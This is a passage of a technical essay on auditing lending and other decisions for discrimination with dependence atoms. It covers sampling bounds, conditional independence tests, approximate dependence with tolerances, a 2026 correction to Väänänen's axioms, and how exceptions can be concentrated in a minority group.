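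Their version of COMPAS has even coarser features. It divides age into five bands and earlier convictions into none, one, two or three, and more than three. Together with sex and three yes-or-no features about juvenile offences, these allow at most 320 profiles for 6,907 people. One profile contains 852 men aged about 26 to 46 with no juvenile record and more than three earlier convictions. Of these men, 542 reoffended and 310 did not, which makes 168,020 violating pairs. But the profile doesn't distinguish a man with four convictions from a man with 30, and a court might well want to.

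For features such as income or exam scores, the auditor can use the order of the values instead of bands. If a higher income should never count against an applicant, the bank should not refuse anyone who earns more than someone it approves. This condition detects the case of the woman who earns 41,300 and allows the rule that requires 45,000. It would miss her case if she earned 41,100, because a threshold between the two incomes would explain the decisions.

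Using the order of feature values makes many more people comparable. The 118 firefighters form 6,903 pairs, of which at most 15 can have equal combined scores. If a higher score must never lead to a worse result, all the pairs with unequal scores can be compared too. Only 114 patterns of passes and failures satisfy both this condition and the atom, one for each place where a threshold could fall. A city that tossed coins would have almost no chance of producing one of them. However, the auditor has to decide which direction is better for each feature, which is easy for an exam score but makes no sense for a postcode. The condition also violates the axiom of coding independence.

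### What to report beside the verdict

A report that a dependence atom is true should also state three things:

1. How many cells contain at least two people.
2. How many cells contain more than one protected value.
3. What share of the population is in each of these two kinds of cell.

Suppose four men and four women apply to a bank for loans, and the bank lends to all the men and none of the women. The counts for three lists of permitted features are as follows.

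| Permitted features | Atom | Cells with at least two people (share of applicants) | Cells with both sexes (share of applicants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, arrears | false | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| postcode | true | 2 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| income, arrears, postcode | true | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Neither pass is evidence that the bank treats men and women alike, because everyone has counterparts only of their own sex when postcode is the only permitted feature, and nobody has a counterpart when all three features are permitted.

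Privacy research already uses similar counts. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) measures the share of cells with only one member and the share whose members all have the same value of a sensitive attribute. When these shares are low, it is harder to identify people or infer their sensitive attributes, and an auditor has more people to compare.

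Percentages of cells can be misleading on their own. If 900 people share one cell and 100 others are each alone in a cell, 99 per cent of the cells have one member, but 90 per cent of the people have a counterpart.

The auditor should also give the shares for each protected group. Suppose a population has 950 men and 50 women. All the men and one of the women share a cell, and every other woman is alone in hers. Then 95.1 per cent of the population is in a cell with both sexes, but only 2 per cent of the women are. The atom could be true even if the bank approved that one woman and refused the other 49.

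### New combinations of values

A high share of comparable people makes a pass more informative about the people on record, but the pass still doesn't cover combinations of permitted values that nobody on record has. If a new applicant falls in an occupied cell, the atom stays true only if the bank repeats the decision it made there, but if the cell is empty, either decision keeps the atom true. The bank could approve every man with a new combination and refuse every woman with one, and the atom would stay true as long as no two of them shared a combination.

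This gap matters for classifiers. Ignatiev and colleagues' test found no bias in the German credit or Ricci datasets, yet all 20 boosted-tree models they trained on parts of these datasets violated unawareness on the feature space for every protected feature.

Ignatiev and colleagues also built a set of rules that reproduces all 118 results in the Ricci data without using race, so the models did not need it to fit the data. They did not allow race in the rules, a restriction they had not placed on the boosted trees.

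## What a sample of the population can show

Auditors often receive only a sample of a bank's records. An atom that holds for the whole population also holds for every sample of it, by downward closure. If the records are accurate, a single violating pair in a sample therefore proves that the atom is false for the population. A sample without violating pairs does not prove that the atom holds for the population, because the sample may be missing one or both members of every violating pair.

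### How often a sample contains a violating pair

In a simple random sample, every set of n people from a population of N is equally likely. A given person is in the sample with probability n/N. That leaves n − 1 places for the other N − 1 people, so the sample contains both members of a given pair with probability

n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose an auditor sees four of the bank's eight applicants. The chance that both applicants 3 and 4 are among them is (4 × 3)/(8 × 7) = 3/14, or about 21 per cent. In all other samples of four, =(income, arrears; decision) is true.

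Samples also understate, on average, how common violations are. Let the number of exceptions be the smallest number of people whose removal makes the atom true. The eight applicants have one exception, or 12.5 per cent. A random sample of four has one exception (25 per cent) if it includes both applicants 3 and 4, and none otherwise. The chance of including both is 3/14, so the expected share is about 5 per cent.

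The expected share of exceptions in a random sample is never higher than the true share. Suppose we remove a smallest set of people that makes the atom true for the population. Removing the members of that set who are in the sample makes the atom true there too, by downward closure. On average, these people make up the same share of the sample as of the population, and removing fewer of the people sampled may be enough. The bias is largest when the sample has few people from each cell. If a bank refuses 20 per cent of the people in a large cell, the average share of exceptions is 16 per cent in a sample of two people from that cell and 19.9 per cent in a sample of ten.

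In a larger example, suppose 10,000 people form 5,000 cells of two, and 100 of these cells are violating pairs. A sample of 1,000 people has about a 1 per cent chance of including both members of any given pair, so it has about a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, chance of including at least one violating pair. On average it includes one. The expected share of exceptions in the sample is therefore 0.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the population.

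The auditor can correct for this by counting only complete cells. The sample contains about 50 of them on average, and about one in 50 is a violating pair, the same proportion as in the population. If the bank had tossed a coin for each applicant, about 25 of the 50 would be violating pairs. *Discovering Reliable Approximate Functional Dependencies* (Mandros, Boley and Vreeken, 2017) similarly corrects an information-based measure of dependence for sample-size bias, so that it stays reliable when data are sparse.

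If a sample of 1,000 records contains no violating pair, the auditor can be fairly confident that the population has fewer than 300 exceptions, or 3 per cent, but cannot conclude that it has none. When decisions are yes or no, each exception can be matched with a different person in the same cell who got the opposite decision. A population with 300 exceptions therefore has at least 300 violating pairs that do not overlap, and a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of these pairs about 95 per cent of the time.

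### Finding the other member of a pair

A paired query needs only one member of a violating pair, because the auditor creates the other by changing that person's features. Suppose the 200 people in the 100 violating pairs, and no one else, would get a different decision if their protected feature changed. They make up 2 per cent of the population, so the probability that a random sample of 150 people includes none of them is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent.

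With records alone, the auditor would need a sample of about 1,700 people to have the same chance of success. The sample must include both members of a violating pair, and the chance of that is about (n/N)² for a particular pair, compared with n/N for a particular person. In a population of a million with the same share of violating pairs, the auditor would need records for about 17,000 people, while 150 paired queries would still be enough.

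If the auditor changes the protected feature for r randomly chosen people and no decision changes, the auditor can reasonably conclude with 95 per cent confidence that changing the feature would alter the decisions for at most about 3/r of the population. For 150 people, the limit is 2 per cent. This limit is more informative than Themis's margin of error, which would be zero.

If nobody can query the model, for instance because the bank has replaced it, the auditor can draw people at random and ask the bank for the records of everyone else in each person's cell. These records supply the counterparts that a paired query would have created. For the population of 10,000, the methods compare as follows.

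| Method | Amount of data | Chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random people | 1,000 records | 63% |
| 1,700 random people | 1,700 records | 95% |
| 150 random people and the rest of their cells | about 300 records | 95% |
| Paired queries for 150 random people | 300 runs of the model | 95% |

The auditor samples people rather than cells, which affects which violations the sample is likely to reveal. *Estimating the Confidence of Conditional Functional Dependencies* (Cormode, Golab and colleagues, 2009) describes a table in which half the rows share one cell and the rest form cells of two. Suppose the table has a million rows and every small cell is a violating pair. A quarter of the rows are exceptions, but a random sample of 1,000 rows has a 78 per cent chance of containing no violating pair. Now suppose the small cells are all consistent, but the bank approved only half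 the people in the large cell. A quarter of the rows are again exceptions, but a random sample of 1,000 cells, with each cell equally likely to be picked, has only a 0.4 per cent chance of including the large one.

Cormode and colleagues solve this by drawing rows at random, estimating the share of exceptions in each drawn row's cell, and averaging the results. Each cell then counts in proportion to its size. Among the eight applicants, a quarter of the draws land in the cell of applicants 3 and 4, where half the people are exceptions, and the rest land in cells without exceptions. The expected result is 12.5 per cent, the true share. The method needs two passes through the full table, but the memory it needs for a given accuracy does not depend on the table's size.

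### Sample sizes when the pattern is unknown

An auditor rarely knows in advance how the violations are spread over cells. Akutsu and Takasu (1993), in *Inferring Approximate Functional Dependencies from Example Data*, studied the simplest test, which draws a random sample and accepts the dependency unless the sample contains a violating pair. Its errors are one-sided, because it never rejects a true dependency. Suppose we want it to detect a share ε of exceptions with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, the sample must have at least about

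√((1 − δ)N/ε)

people, and for large populations a sample of about

2√(N ln(1/δ)/ε) / (1 − 3ε)

is enough for any pattern of violations. With N = 10,000, ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, these formulas give about 970 and 3,600.

Violations are hardest to find when each violating pair is in a separate cell. Akutsu and Takasu prove the upper limit by converting any table into one with this arrangement without making violations easier to find. The conversion can lose up to half the exceptions, but it need not lose any when decisions are yes or no, so the 1,700 people calculated above are enough for any pattern of exceptions. If the 100 exceptions are all in one cell, with 100 approvals and 100 refusals, about 360 people are enough, because any approved person from that cell forms a violating pair with any refused one.

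Jyrki Kivinen and Heikki Mannila, whom Fröhlich and colleagues credit with formalising several measures of approximate dependence, published bounds in 1995 on the sample size each measure requires. If ε is the share of rows that must be removed for the dependency to hold, the sample size grows with the square root of N, the number of rows in the table. If ε is the share of all pairs of rows that violate the dependency, a sample size proportional to 1/ε is enough for a table of any size, because the sample can be split into pairs, each of which violates the dependency with probability ε.

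The second bound is useful when violations are concentrated in large cells. In the population of 10,000, however, only 100 of about 50 million pairs violate the atom, so 1/ε is about 500,000, far more than the number of people.

### Decisions that involve chance

If a lottery or an official's judgement may legitimately affect decisions, the auditor has to test conditional independence instead of the dependence atom. A sample cannot show with certainty whether conditional independence holds.

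A permutation test shuffles the protected values among the people in each cell and recalculates the difference in approvals. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. If it is small, chance is an unlikely explanation, and auditors often treat a value below 5 per cent as evidence of dependence.

Among the eight applicants, only applicants 3 and 4 share a cell and have different decisions. Shuffling their sexes gives two equally likely arrangements, one with the man approved and one with the woman approved, so the p-value is 1/2. The pair therefore provides almost no evidence of bias against women, although it refutes the dependence atom with certainty. Five cells, each with one approved man and one refused woman, would give a p-value of 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

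The usual tests work well with few cells, but *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that they quickly lose the ability to detect dependence as the number of conditioning features grows. The counts in each cell become too small to compare.

Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many people a test needs. The test must be right at least two thirds of the time in two situations. In one, the decision is conditionally independent of the protected feature. In the other, the distribution is at least ε away from every distribution with this property. The distance is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In between, either answer is acceptable. With yes-or-no decisions, two protected values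 and c cells, the required sample size is proportional to

max(√c/ε², min(c^(7/8)/ε, c^(6/7)/ε^(8/7))).

No test can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

Suppose that there are about 1,000 cells, half the people in each are women, and the bank approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. Then ε is roughly 0.1. Permitting another yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cells and multiplies the required sample by about 1.8. If instead the same gap affects only 1 per cent of applicants, ε falls to roughly 0.001 and the required sample becomes about 7,500 times as large.

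The test by Canonne and colleagues needs at least four people in a cell to learn anything from it. For each cell, it estimates the square of

Pr(man, yes) × Pr(woman, no) − Pr(man, no) × Pr(woman, yes),

which is zero exactly when decision and sex are independent in that cell. Squaring stops opposite biases in different cells from cancelling out, but it takes four people to estimate the square without bias. A violating pair takes only two. If 1,000 applicants are spread at random over 10,000 equally likely cells, about 47 cells will have at least two people, but probably none will have four.

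Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, reduced the sample size needed for a different measure of distance, conditional mutual information. This is the average amount that a person's sex reveals about the decision once we know the permitted features. Their method removes a term that grew with 1/ε² from the best earlier bound. They also proved that no test can do much better for yes-or-no decisions and two sexes. The same ε does not stand for the same amount of discrimination in both measures, because the gap between 60 and 40 per cent is roughly 0.1 in total variation but only 0.02 in mutual information.

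Their method creates artificial applicants by pairing one person's decision with the sex of another person from the same cell. Decision and sex are independent within cells in these artificial data, so a large enough difference from the real data is evidence that the two are dependent within cells in the real data.

### Features with continuous values

When a permitted feature is continuous, such as an exact income, no two people in a sample share a value. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that conditional independence is then untestable without further assumptions. If a test reports dependence at most 5 per cent of the time whenever conditional independence holds, for every continuous distribution of the permitted feature, then it also reports dependence at most 5 per cent of the time when conditional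 independence fails, whatever the sample size. Such a test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random in 5 per cent of cases.

This result requires at least one permitted feature to be continuous. The decision and the protected feature can be discrete, such as a yes-or-no loan decision and sex recorded as two values. If the permitted features have only a few combinations of values, the auditor can test each combination separately.

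*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the problem is so hard with an example in which two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two seem strongly related, and the third seems irrelevant, although it fully explains the relation. If men were more likely than women to have an income with a high thirtieth decimal, and the bank favoured such incomes, its decision would be conditionally independent of sex given income, but no auditor would think to check that decimal.

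Real incomes are in whole cents, so the theorem does not strictly apply to bank records. But an auditor with few repeated incomes still has to assume that people with similar incomes have similar chances of approval, and that the share of women changes only gradually with income. These assumptions exclude the decimal-place example. The auditor can test conditional independence without these assumptions, even with continuous features, if the exact odds of approval are known for each combination of permitted values, as in a lottery with published rules.

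Shah and Peters propose a test based on two regressions, one predicting the decision from the permitted features and the other predicting the protected feature from them. The auditor multiplies each person's two prediction errors and averages the products. If conditional independence holds and the regressions are accurate enough, the average should be close to zero. They are accurate enough if the product of their mean squared errors, measured against the true averages given the permitted features, shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size.

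Poor predictions can cause false alarms. Suppose the share of men and the approval rate both jump at an income of 45,000, but the regressions smooth out the jumps. Both predictions are then too high just below 45,000 and too low just above it, so their errors tend to have the same sign. The test may therefore report a link between sex and approval even if the bank ignores sex. In a related family of tests, He and colleagues trace the false alarms to errors of this kind. The simplest version of the regression test can also miss real bias if the bank favours men at some incomes and women at others, because the opposite effects can average to zero.

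*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) analyses tests that group people with similar permitted values and shuffle within each group. Groups can be as small as two. For example, the auditor could sort applicants by income, pair each one with a neighbour, and look at the pairs in which a man and a woman got different decisions. If sex makes no difference, the man should have been approved in about half of these pairs. Treating each pair as a fair coin toss, the probability that the man was approved in 30 or more of 40 such pairs is about 1 in 900.

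Chen and colleagues prove that using pairs reduces power by at most a constant when the distribution of decisions and sexes changes smoothly with the permitted features. They also prove an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, which depends on how much that distribution varies within groups. The auditor has to form the groups without looking at decisions or sexes.

*Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) shuffles one variable across the whole sample and refits the regression after each shuffle. It proves that the test controls false alarms at any sample size if the shuffled variable is independent of all the others together. If the auditor shuffles sex, the guarantee requires men and women to have the same distribution of incomes and the same chance of approval at each income, so it does not cover a population in which men earn more.

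### Errors that create or hide violations

All of this assumes that the records are accurate. Väänänen argues that any database of significant size contains errors made by people or in transmission, and that exact dependence is therefore rare in practice. If a clerk records one refusal as an approval in a cell of 500 people whom the bank refused, that error creates 499 violating pairs. The auditor could make the atom true by removing that one record, so the number of exceptions measures the size of the problem better than the number of pairs does.

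Errors can also hide a violation. If the bank had mistakenly recorded applicant 4's income as low, she would share a cell with applicants 7 and 8, whom the bank also refused, and the eight records would satisfy =(income, arrears; decision). An auditor who finds a violating pair should therefore check both records against the original applications, and an auditor who finds none should check a sample of records the same way.

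Rounding can create false violations in the same way as income bands. If the bank requires an income of 45,000 but records incomes to the nearest thousand, applicants who earn 44,600 and 45,400 look alike in the records but get different decisions. If more men than women at the recorded value earn over 45,000, a test of conditional independence may also wrongly suggest that sex affects approval. *A Sample Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025) warns that discretizing continuous variables often biases statistical conclusions, and proposes a test that accounts for this.

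A missing permitted feature has a similar effect. If the bank legitimately considers the size of the requested loan but leaves it out of the data it sends, two people with the same income and arrears may get different decisions because they asked for different amounts. Adding the missing column would remove the violation. The auditor also has to decide how to handle blank entries. Treating "blank" as an ordinary value may put people with different true values in the same cell, but leaving out everyone with a blank may hide real violations.

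The bank may also have updated its model between two decisions. Suppose the old model approves everyone in a certain cell and the new one refuses everyone in it. Each model handles 1,000 applicants from the cell, of whom 800 are men under the old model and 400 are men under the new one. Overall, the bank approves 800 of 1,200 men (67 per cent) and 200 of 800 women (25 per cent), although neither model considers sex.

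The auditor can handle this by adding the model's version number to the permitted features, which limits comparisons to people assessed by the same version. But if the bank updates its model every day, few people will be comparable. And if the bank uses one version for men and another for women, permitting the version number hides the discrimination, so the auditor also needs to know how the bank assigned applicants to versions.

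Updates also undermine the statistical tests, because most of them assume the records are independent draws from one stable distribution. Derr and Williamson note that statistics and machine learning rely heavily on this assumption, although critics have long considered it inadequate.

### Samples that are not random

A bank has approved all of its current borrowers. If an auditor sees only their records, the decision column contains only "yes", so every dependence atom about approval is true. A sample of only refused applicants who complained has the same problem. Borrowers' records can still reveal violations in other decisions, such as interest rates.

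Complaints are more useful if the auditor also obtains the records of everyone else in the complainants' cells. From applicant 4's complaint, for example, the auditor would find applicant 3. A violating pair is valid evidence however the auditor found it, because downward closure applies to every subset of the population, random or not. But 50 violating pairs found through complaints do not show how common violations are, since they could be the only ones among a million applicants or a small fraction of the violating pairs.

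Tests of conditional independence are more vulnerable to biased samples. Suppose a fair lottery approves half of the 100 men and half of the 100 women in a cell. The auditor surveys all of them, and 40 per cent of the refused women reply, but only 20 per cent of each other group. That gives replies from 10 approved and 20 refused women, and 10 approved and 10 refused men. Among those who replied, the approval rate is 33 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, even though the lottery was fair.

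The bank should not choose the sample itself. In the population of 10,000 with 100 violating pairs, it could leave out one member of each pair and hand over the other 9,900 records, which would satisfy the atom exactly.

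## Dependence that allows a share of exceptions

One wrong record is enough to make a dependence atom false in a table of a million people. An auditor who expects clerical errors, or who accepts that loan officers sometimes override the rules, may prefer a version of the atom that tolerates a few exceptions. Väänänen defines one with a tolerance p between 0 and 1:

A table satisfies the approximate dependence atom =_p(A; D) if and only if removing at most a share p of its rows can make =(A; D) true.

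When p = 0, this is the ordinary atom. The payroll in which only Julia's salary differs from the rest of her department's satisfies =_p(department; salary) with p = 1/6.

To find the smallest possible p, an auditor can treat each cell separately. Everyone left in a cell must have the same decision, so the cheapest method is to keep the people with the most common decision and remove the rest. If n(a, d) people in cell a got decision d, and the table has n people, the smallest tolerance is

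1 − (1/n) Σ max n(a, d),

where the sum runs over the cells and the maximum over the decisions. For the eight applicants, with income and arrears permitted, we keep both people in three cells and one of applicants 3 and 4. That is seven of eight people, so the smallest p is 1/8. When decisions are yes or no, this is also the share of decisions that the bank would have to change. Instead of removing applicant 4, it could approve her.

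Approximate atoms are not downward closed, meaning that a table can satisfy one while part of the table does not. The bank's table satisfies the atom with p = 1/8, but the part that contains only applicants 3 and 4 requires p = 1/2. Adding records can also repair a violation, which is impossible with the exact atom. If 12 more people with low incomes applied and the bank refused them all, the share of exceptions would fall from 1 in 8 to 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. A bank can therefore improve its result by attracting applicants whom it would refuse anyway, without treating anyone differently.

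A tolerance is also easy to meet when one decision is rare. Suppose a bank approves 5 per cent of its applicants, all of them men. Removing those men leaves only refusals, so the bank satisfies the atom with p = 5 per cent for any list of permitted features, even an empty one.

### Three ways to count violations

The smallest share of rows to remove is one of three error measures that Kivinen and Mannila introduced in 1995. Another is the share of rows that belong to at least one violating pair. The third is the share of pairs that violate the dependency, where each pair counts in both orders and a row can also pair with itself, so eight applicants make 64 pairs. The bank's table gives these results:

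| Permitted features | Violating pairs | Rows in a violating pair | Rows to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30/64 | 8/8 | 3/8 |
| income | 6/64 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| income, arrears | 2/64 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| income, arrears, postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Permitting arrears as well as income cuts the number of violating pairs by two thirds and the number of people in them by half, but one applicant must still be removed for the dependence to hold.

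An auditor can use the share of rows in a violating pair to see how many people could point to a comparable applicant with a different decision. But a single clerical error in a large cell inflates this share, as it does the number of violating pairs, so the share of rows to remove better measures how far the bank departed from a rule.

Researchers have since proposed many other measures, and Parciak, Weytjens and colleagues (2025) note that they are difficult to compare. For finding dependencies in real data, *Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* recommends one called μ, which corrects for rare decisions and for small cells. Pick an applicant at random, then pick someone from the same cell, possibly the same person again. In the bank's table, the two have the same decision with probability 7/8. If we shuffled the decisions among the eight applicants, this probability would be 41/56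 on average. The measure is the bank's improvement over shuffling, as a share of the largest possible improvement:

μ = (7/8 − 41/56) / (1 − 41/56) = 8/15.

If a bank approves a random 5 per cent of a large number of applicants, μ is close to zero unless most cells are very small. An auditor who reports μ next to p can therefore tell whether the bank met its tolerance only because it approves so few people.

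### Multiteams

Merging identical rows does not affect the exact atom, but it can change the smallest p. Reducing the eight applicants to five distinct rows of income, arrears and decision raises the smallest p from 1/8 to 1/5, because one of the five rows must still be removed.

Väänänen's solution is to use multiteams, tables that can contain the same row more than once. Durand, Hannula and colleagues (2015), in *Approximation and Dependence via Multiteam Semantics*, define a multiteam as a table together with a function that gives the number of copies of each row. When two rows merge, their numbers of copies add up:

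| Income | Arrears | Decision | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | no | yes | 2 |
| high | yes | yes | 1 |
| high | yes | no | 1 |
| low | no | no | 2 |
| low | yes | no | 2 |

The table again represents eight people, and the smallest p is 1/8.

Durand and colleagues also introduce an operator ⟨q⟩ that applies to any formula. The formula ⟨q⟩φ means that φ is true of some part of the table containing at least a share q of the rows, so =_p(A; D) is the same as ⟨1 − p⟩ =(A; D). When one operator follows another, the shares multiply. Suppose a bank discards 10 per cent of its records as unreliable and reports that the rest satisfy the atom with a tolerance of 10 per cent. The exact atom may then hold for only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the original records, so the auditor can conclude only that the full table satisfies the atom with a tolerance of 19 per cent.

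### Adding up exceptions

Väänänen gives seven axioms and rules for approximate atoms. Most resemble the rules for exact ones. Permitting more features, for instance, never increases the tolerance that a table needs. The main difference is in transitivity, where the exceptions add up:

If a table satisfies =_p(A; B) and =_q(B; D), and p + q is at most 1, then it also satisfies =_{p+q}(A; D).

Removing the exceptions to both atoms deletes at most a share p + q of the table. The remaining rows satisfy both exact atoms, and therefore =(A; D) by ordinary transitivity. The full table therefore satisfies =(A; D) with at most a share p + q of exceptions. Suppose a bank assigns each applicant a credit grade. If income and arrears determine the grade with 3 per cent exceptions, and the grade determines the decision with 2 per cent exceptions, then income and arrears determine the decision with at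 most 5 per cent exceptions.

The true share can be lower, because some people may be exceptions to both atoms. But a table constructed by Fröhlich and colleagues shows that it can equal the full sum. In the bank's terms, the table has five borrowers with the same income and arrears. One has grade A and pays 5 per cent interest. The other four have grade B, and one of them pays 6 per cent while three pay 7 per cent. One borrower must be removed for income and arrears to determine the grade, and one for the grade to determine the interest rate. But two must be removed for income and arrears to determine the interest rate, because all the remaining borrowers must then pay the same rate.

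### The 2026 correction

Väänänen also stated that the rules were complete, meaning they could derive every approximate atom that follows from a finite set of others. In 2026, Nicolas Fröhlich, Matilda Häggblom, Åsa Hirvonen and Minna Hirvonen found a counterexample. The rules are sound, so whatever they derive follows from the premises, but they sometimes give a larger tolerance than necessary.

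The counterexample is easier to follow with people in it. Suppose 16 applicants have the same income and arrears, and the bank gives each of them a risk grade, a fraud rating and an affordability rating. We know four things:

- After removing at most two applicants, everyone has the same risk grade and fraud rating.
- After removing at most four applicants, everyone has the same risk grade and affordability rating.
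- The risk grade determines the decision with at most four exceptions.
- The fraud and affordability ratings together determine the decision without exceptions.

By the rules, removing six applicants is enough to ensure that everyone left has the same decision. We can remove two to make the risk grade constant and four more to make the decision constant. Alternatively, we can remove two and then four to make both ratings constant, which makes the decision constant too.

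Removing five applicants is always enough. Let k be the number of applicants whose risk grade differs from the usual one. If we remove these k applicants and the four exceptions to the third statement, we remove at most k + 4 people, and everyone left has the same decision. We can instead remove everyone with an unusual fraud or affordability rating. Among applicants with the usual risk grade, at most 2 − k have an unusual fraud rating and at most 4 − k have an unusual affordability rating. Including the k applicants with an unusual risk grade, this removes at most 6 − k people. The first method removes at most five people if k is 0 or 1, and the second does if k is 1 or 2.

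The limit of five can't be lowered. Suppose three applicants have only an unusual affordability rating, one has both an unusual affordability rating and an unusual risk grade, and one has only an unusual fraud rating. If the bank refuses these five and approves the other 11, all four statements are true and there are five exceptions.

The same argument works for shares in a table of any size, giving 5/16 where the rules give 6/16. The rules give a higher figure because they add the exceptions along each chain separately. Adding them this way cannot account for the fact that the more applicants have an unusual risk grade, the fewer others can have unusual ratings.

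Fröhlich and colleagues prove that the rules are complete when every atom has at most one variable on the left and exactly one on the right, and every tolerance is a rational number. Väänänen's proof contained an error even for this case. Longer lists of variables may require more rules, and it is not known whether any finite set of rules would be complete.

A derived tolerance is an upper limit on the share of exceptions. If the bank promised at most 5 per cent exceptions and the rules give 4 per cent, it kept its promise. If the rules give 6 per cent, the bank may still have kept its promise, so the auditor should count the exceptions directly. The atoms must also describe the same table. If one tolerance is for all applicants and another is only for approved borrowers, their sum has no clear meaning.

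### The difficulty of checking a tolerance

For a single atom, a program can find the smallest p by reading the records once, counting the decisions in each cell and applying the formula. Fröhlich and colleagues prove that checking an approximate atom is harder in one technical sense than checking an exact one, though this matters little for an audit. A first-order formula can express an exact atom, as the condition that no two rows form a violating pair, but some approximate atoms cannot be expressed by any such formula. Checking the approximate atom with p = 1/2 is LOGSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

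Finding the smallest share of rows to remove can be much harder when a dependency compares people by similarity instead of equality. According to *Functional Dependencies with Predicates* (2023), the problem becomes NP-complete for several kinds of such dependency. We can treat each cell separately under equality because equality is transitive, but similarity usually isn't. If incomes within 1,000 of each other count as similar, then 44,900 is similar to both 44,000 and 45,800, but those two are not similar to each other. The rows therefore don't divide into separate cells, and removing one person can resolve conflicts with many others.

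For yes-or-no decisions, the problem remains easy. Every conflict is between an approved applicant and a refused one, so the smallest number of people to remove equals the largest number of conflicting pairs in which no person appears twice. Fast algorithms can compute this number. The problem can be hard only when there are three or more possible decisions, such as different interest rates.

Checking a claim that combines two rules is also hard. Suppose a bank says it made some decisions by income and arrears, with a few exceptions, and the others by credit score, but didn't record which rule it used for whom. The auditor has to find out whether any division of the records fits the claim. Fröhlich and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete even when one atom has a tolerance of 3/13 and the other is exact. A fast method exists when both atoms are exact.

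The unusual fraction comes from the proof, which translates the logical puzzle 3SAT into a table. Each condition of the puzzle becomes ten smaller ones with two rows each. If the original condition can be met, seven of the 20 rows can go to the exact atom and the other 13 to the approximate atom. The approximate atom can hold ten rows without exceptions, so the remaining three require a tolerance of 3/13. If the bank had recorded which rule it used for each applicant, the auditor could count the exceptions to each rule.

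### Exceptions concentrated in a minority

A tolerance limits the number of exceptions but not who they are. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall into ten cells of 100, each with 95 members of a majority and five members of a minority. The bank approves the majority members in five cells and refuses them in the other five. In every cell, it makes the opposite decision for the minority members, even though they have the same permitted features as the majority members.

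Each cell has five exceptions, so the bank meets a tolerance of 5 per cent. Both groups have an approval rate of 50 per cent, so comparing overall approval rates does not reveal the problem either.

Choosing another error measure would not help. The share of rows in a violating pair is 100 per cent, but it would also be 100 per cent if the bank had made five random mistakes in each cell. Any measure that uses only the permitted features and decisions gives the same result in both cases, so the auditor needs to know who belongs to the minority to tell them apart.

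Lowering the tolerance helps only partly. If a group makes up a share s of the applicants, a tolerance of p still allows up to a share p/s of that group to be exceptions. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, ten of the 50 minority members, or one in five, could be exceptions.

Partial proxies cause a similar problem. Suppose a town has two postcodes with 500 applicants each. In one, 460 are white and 40 are black, and in the other the numbers are reversed. Postcode determines race with 80 exceptions, or 8 per cent. If a bank approves every white applicant and refuses every black one, its decisions satisfy =_p(postcode; decision) with p = 8 per cent, by transitivity. If postcode determined race exactly, the bank would pass even with p = 0.

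The example of the ten cells follows from the same rule. If we guess that everyone belongs to the majority, we are right 95 per cent of the time, so any list of permitted features determines group membership with at most 5 per cent exceptions. The permitted features and group membership together determine the bank's decisions exactly. A tolerance as large as a minority's share of the population therefore allows any rule based on the permitted features and membership of that minority.

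### Reporting exceptions by group

One reply is to keep the tolerance but report the exceptions separately for each group. In the ten cells, none of the 950 majority members and all 50 minority members would be exceptions. The auditor has to find the exceptions in the whole table before dividing them by group, because each group's records satisfy the exact atom on their own.

These figures can depend on an arbitrary choice when a cell is evenly split. Removing either applicant 3 or applicant 4 satisfies the atom, so the bank's one exception can be a man or a woman. *The Cost of Representation by Subset Repairs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two cells, each containing a man and a woman with conflicting values. A smallest repair can delete both women, or one woman and one man. The auditor could report the lowest and highest possible number of exceptions in each group.

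Men and women can also be treated unequally when their shares of exceptions are equal. Suppose two cells each contain 100 men and 100 women. In one, the bank approves everyone except 20 women. In the other, it refuses everyone except 20 men. Across the two cells, 10 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women are exceptions, but every exception favours men. The report should therefore distinguish approved exceptions from refused ones.

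The label "exception" does not show who was wronged. If a cell has three refused women and one approved man, the man is the exception, though the women have the complaint. In small groups, a few clerical errors can make a large difference, since one error among 50 minority members is 2 per cent of the group.

A stricter approach requires the remaining table to keep a minimum share of each group. Liu and colleagues study this for data cleaning, where programs delete rows to make a table satisfy its dependencies. They used US census data in which 20 per cent of people had a disability, and added four times as many errors to the records of disabled people as to the others. Deleting the fewest rows needed to satisfy nine dependencies left 64.25 per cent of the records, but only 9 per cent of those belonged to disabled people. A faster approximate method left no disabled people. With the share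 of disabled people kept at 20 per cent, only 34.25 per cent of the records could stay.

Applied to the ten cells, this requirement reveals that the bank treats the two groups differently. In each cell, we can keep either the 95 majority members or the five minority members, but not both. The largest remaining table with a 5 per cent minority share keeps the minority in five cells and the majority in the other five. It contains 25 + 475 = 500 people, so the necessary tolerance rises from 5 to 50 per cent.

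The bank with the two postcodes still passes at 8 per cent under the same requirement. Removing the 40 black applicants from one postcode and the 40 white applicants from the other leaves 460 of each group, so both groups keep their shares. The exceptions are also split equally between the groups, and differ only in that the white applicants were approved and the black applicants were refused.

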